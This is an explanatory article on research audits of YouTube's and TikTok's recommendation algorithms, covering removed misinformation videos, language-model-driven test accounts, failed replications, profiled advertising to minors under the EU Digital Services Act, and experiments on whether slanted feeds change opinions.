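About a year after the experiment, KInIT checked which of the labelled videos were still on YouTube. Of the 449 videos promoting misinformation, including the seed videos, 64 (about 14 percent) were gone. A much smaller share of the debunking videos (8 of 760) and neutral videos (41 of 2,042) had disappeared, so ordinary turnover does not explain the difference.

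About half of the missing videos that had promoted misinformation were about vaccines, and another 15 percent were about flat earth. Srba and colleagues took this as a sign that YouTube was concentrating on major misinformation topics. However, some creators may have deleted their own videos, and the published counts do not separate those from videos YouTube removed.

The other 86 percent of the videos promoting misinformation were still online. YouTube had promised in January 2019 to recommend borderline videos less, so leaving these videos online did not in itself break the promise. YouTube may also have judged some of them differently from KInIT's annotators.

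YouTube has since loosened at least one of its misinformation rules. According to Popular Science's *YouTube is full of election lies, and no one is stopping it*, the company announced a crackdown on election conspiracy theories in December 2020 and reversed it in June 2023, while conceding that removing such videos had helped "curb some misinformation". The watchdog group Media Matters later examined 286 videos containing election misinformation and found that roughly 30 percent were making money from ads or paid promotion. Elections were not among KInIT's topics, but the reversal shows that the rules can change quickly. The audit's figures describe YouTube in March 2021 and may no longer hold.

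## Later audits by the institute and by others

Other researchers have since found that YouTube's recommendations also adjust quickly when an account switches from one kind of political video to another, although the home page can still reflect the earlier viewing history. KInIT has moved on to auditing TikTok, using automated accounts that react to the videos they receive. Its results depend heavily on the topic, and when it tried to repeat older TikTok audits, it found that such findings are hard to reproduce.

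### Agents that react to recommendations

KInIT's YouTube audit covered a single month and relied heavily on labelling by hand. In 2021 the same ten researchers also published a four-page paper on making such audits continuous and automatic, *Towards Continuous Automatic Audits of Social Media Adaptive Behavior*. The institute pursued this goal from August 2024 to June 2026 in its AI-Auditology project, with EU money from Slovakia's recovery plan.

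Automatic labelling solves only part of the problem. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers still write audit scripts by hand and by intuition, so the agents cover few situations and behave unlike real people. They name "model-based auditing" as a partial remedy. As the term suggests, a model of the user determines some of the choices that a script used to fix in advance.

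Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, describe how KInIT's newer agents choose what to watch:

1. The program collects the video's title, description and other details, and a speech recognition model transcribes the audio.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model made by OpenAI, receives this text along with the agent's assigned topic and stance. It labels the video's topic and, where relevant, its stance.
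3. A fixed rule turns the labels into an action. If the video matches the agent's topic and stance, the agent watches it to the end, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise, the agent skips it after a second or two.

GPT-4.1 got the topic right 95 to 98 percent of the time on 350 videos the team had labelled by hand. It got the stance right 90 to 100 percent of the time, but that test used only 50 videos per topic. The test videos came from TikTok's search, so they may have been easier to label than the average video in a feed.

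Unlike the 2021 script, these agents respond to what the platform recommends, so the audit captures some of the feedback between a user and the algorithm. The language model also labels every video, so the researchers can follow a feed day by day instead of at three points, as in 2021.

But an agent with fixed interests that likes every matching video and skips all the others is still a crude imitation of a real user. The same model also controls the agent and labels the results, so a mistake can distort both the viewing history and the measurement.

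### Repeating older TikTok audits

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tested whether the findings of earlier audits still held. In January and February 2025, a KInIT team reran experiments, mainly from two studies, on what drives TikTok's recommendations. The older study was by then more than three and a half years old.

The work took about nine person-months over five months. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other study's code no longer worked. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times while the team was working. It also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there.

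In each scenario, two new accounts scrolled through four sessions of up to 250 videos. One was the control, and the other differed in one way, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed creators. The team compared the two feeds, mostly by checking how many hashtags the videos had in common.

The earlier studies found that following a creator affected recommendations most, and that watching a video for longer had about as much effect as liking it. In 2025, watch time had the strongest effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were also less alike, with an average similarity of 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in the older study.

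It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a change at TikTok. The team requested the accounts' data under EU privacy law and found that the likes and follows were missing for most of them. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. If TikTok's algorithm never received them, following would seem to have little effect even if it still mattered in the phone app. The older work also had flaws, such as agents that spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to prefer than watching other videos.

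The results also depended on the measure. With a strict measure of hashtag similarity, an account's country had a very large effect on its feed. With a looser one, accounts in different countries were still around 65 percent similar, compared with 80 to 90 percent within the same country. Most scenarios relied on a single pair of accounts. The study is therefore better evidence that audits are hard to repeat than that TikTok changed in any particular way.

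### Polarising topics on TikTok

The audit by Pecher and colleagues comes closer to the questions KInIT asked in 2021. Its 68 accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos. Each account had an interest in flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics, and all but four also had a stance on it. The accounts connected through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026.

Each agent first built a history by searching for videos that matched its interest and watching 25 or more of them. After a day's wait, it spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, usually for 15 days. Cooking served as a neutral topic for comparison.

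Half of the 64 single-stance accounts started with a history of both cooking and their polarising topic. About 70 percent of their feeds soon matched their interests, but almost all of that was cooking. After three days, the agents watched another 25 videos on the polarising topic, which made little difference.

The other half started with only the polarising topic but watched and liked cooking videos whenever TikTok recommended them. There were eight such accounts for each topic, and their feeds developed very differently.

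| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | What happened to the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 6 | Mostly unrelated videos at first, then cooking |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few vaccine videos early on, then cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | Flat earth videos increased at first, but cooking dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics soon made up 60 to 80 percent and stayed dominant |

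Pecher and colleagues describe the decline of the first three topics as a "neutralising effect", but the agents contributed to it by liking every cooking video they saw. Because every account assigned to these three topics did this, the audit can't show what TikTok would recommend to someone who cared only about vaccines.

Still, the same habit did not push politics out of the feed, so the topic mattered. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the top hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. TikTok may deliberately limit some topics, but the audit could not show this directly.

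The 2021 audit left open whether an unrelated interest can push conspiracy videos out of the recommendations. In the flat earth result on TikTok, an interest in cooking appears to have done so without debunking videos.

The results also varied by stance. Nearly all the flat earth videos went to accounts that had started with videos promoting the theory, and most of what they received promoted it too. Accounts with an anti-vaccine history received an average of only two vaccine videos in 15 days. For politics, accounts on the left and the right both received mostly videos from their own side, in similar numbers.

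The last four accounts followed both sides of US politics. The political recommendations they received leaned heavily left, and slightly more so over time. Earlier studies had found that TikTok pushed users to the right. Four accounts over nine days are weak evidence of a reversal, and Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that political events at the time may have influenced the result.

These agents also used TikTok's website, where likes may not register. If so, most of the personalization came from how long they watched.

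### Advertising to minors

KInIT has also used its agents to check compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which bans platforms from targeting advertisements at minors based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Under the DSA, a video is an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban doesn't cover videos by influencers whom brands pay directly, or by companies promoting their products on their own accounts.

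*The DSA's Blind Spot* compared what TikTok showed to minors and adults in Germany in December 2025. The team created pairs of accounts with the same gender and interest, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each account used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days. Three pairs followed beauty, fitness and gaming. The team dropped a fourth pair, which followed politics, because its feeds contained material that was difficult for both the labelling model and the human annotators.

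A model that can interpret images used three frames from each video to sort the videos into four groups: formal advertisements, commercial videos with a disclosure label, commercial videos without one, and everything else. Two researchers checked 113 videos and agreed with the model's classification for about 90 percent of them. Of the 7,095 videos in the feeds, the model classified 1,346 as some kind of advertising, and more than half of those had no label.

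The team measured profiling by taking the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracting the share of ads on that subject among accounts of the same age with other interests. If 90 percent of a gaming account's ads are about gaming, compared with 5 percent for the other accounts, the profiling effect is 85 percentage points.

For commercial videos outside the legal definition, the effect was 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 points for adults, so strong profiling was not unique to minors. The paper highlights the contrast between the effect for minors and the 10 to 16 points for formal ads shown to adults, but that comparison involves different kinds of content as well as different ages.

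Any personalized feed would also produce some of this effect. The agents liked beauty videos, for instance, so TikTok recommended more of them, and some of those promoted products. The audit can't separate this from deliberate targeting by advertisers. The distinction matters less for the paper's legal argument, because the minor sees personalized advertising either way.

The finding that TikTok complied with the ban on profiling rests on very little data. The three minors saw only 28 formal ads in total, compared with 515 for the adults. That gap suggests TikTok restricts such ads for minors, but 28 ads are too few to rule out profiling in those they still see. Three of the gaming minor's seven formal ads were about gaming, which was significant under the paper's test. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

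### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the auditors relied largely on documents, interviews and one-off checks. YouTube's auditors, for example, wrote that they had validated how the platform tells minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure.

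The KInIT group proposes supplementing conventional audits with tests that run simulated users for weeks and use measures fixed in advance. Outside researchers could run these tests or check the official results. Conventional audits would still cover what simulated users can't observe, such as security and internal procedures. The group also argues that the DSA permits researchers to use automated accounts to study systemic risks, even where a platform's terms forbid such accounts.

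### How long a viewing history lasts on YouTube

KInIT's newer audits all concern TikTok, so they cannot show whether its YouTube findings still hold. Two US-focused studies tested how YouTube responds when the viewing on an account changes. Both sorted videos by political leaning rather than by whether they promoted misinformation.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used bots that first copied part of a real person's viewing history. Some bots then continued to copy it, while others, the "counterfactual bots", switched to a different pattern. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the switch. KInIT's 2021 design had no comparison of this kind.

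To see how long an old watch history keeps affecting recommendations, the team had bots watch 30 or 120 videos from the history of a heavy consumer of far-right content. The bots then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate videos.

Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the list beside the video after 30 to 40 moderate videos, whether the earlier history was short or long. Bots that had not switched to moderate videos kept receiving almost as much partisan content as before, so the passage of time does not explain the change. The video on the screen may explain some of it, since the two groups had different videos open, but that alone should have produced the full change at the first moderate video, and it took about 30.

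The home page adjusted more slowly. Its average leaning became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained after 90. A longer far-right history also slowed the change. This slow adjustment conflicts with the sudden drop on the home page described in the draft of KInIT's journal article, but fits the weak recovery for 9/11 in the published version.

A second experiment examined what happens when a user only follows the recommendations. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a person's history. One then continued to copy that person, while the other three respectively picked the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video and a random home page video. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average than the bot that copied the person. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content.

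Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect compared with what committed viewers choose for themselves. The recommendations could still include many partisan videos. The researchers ran the experiments in early 2023, after YouTube's 2019 changes, using bots that watched at an accelerated pace. They also scored whole channels, which can hide differences between videos.

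Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used a design that looks more like KInIT's. Their 360 automated accounts watched 30 videos from one of six political groups, then 30 from the same group or another. After each video, the team recorded the first 20 recommendations on the home page. They counted an account as escaping its old group once recommended videos from the new group outnumbered those from the old one and continued to do so.

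How quickly accounts escaped depended heavily on the direction. Accounts took an average of 1.2 videos to leave the far right. Moving from the far left to the far right took 29 videos, but the reverse took only two. Accounts with a left-wing or centrist history did not switch to right-wing recommendations within 30 videos.

New videos can outnumber the old ones long before the old ones disappear, so an escape after one or two videos does not necessarily contradict the slower change that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found on the home page. The "left" group also included popular late-night talk shows, so some of the apparent political leaning may reflect the popularity of comedy.

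In the final stage, each account watched the top recommendation on its home page 30 times in a row. The recommendations tended to drift towards the political centre and away from both extremes. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* similarly found that recommendation chains beginning with a World Health Organization video on vaccines contained very few anti-vaccine videos. Because of their starting point, these chains provide little evidence about users who already have a history of watching anti-vaccine videos, the group that KInIT's agents were meant to represent.

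### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether filter bubbles affect what people believe. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, run on a website that resembled YouTube.

In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, while the recommendations were evenly split for others. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again immediately after it.

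The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals who received them chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than liberals with balanced recommendations, while conservatives who received them chose a share of liberal videos 12 points lower than conservatives with balanced ones. The slanted recommendations had significant effects on policy views only in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 further to the right than those with balanced recommendations, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 further.

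The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole" by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The difference had no detectable effect on their opinions.

These results count against the claim that a slanted feed quickly radicalizes most viewers. But the sessions lasted only 23 minutes on average, and the bubble was mild, with three of four recommendations matching instead of two. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group.

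The choice of topics limits what the experiments can show about conspiracy theories. Many people already have firm views on gun control, whereas someone who has never thought about chemtrails might be easier to persuade. The team considered more worrying subjects, including vaccine scepticism, but rejected them because deliberately showing people such videos would have raised serious ethical problems.
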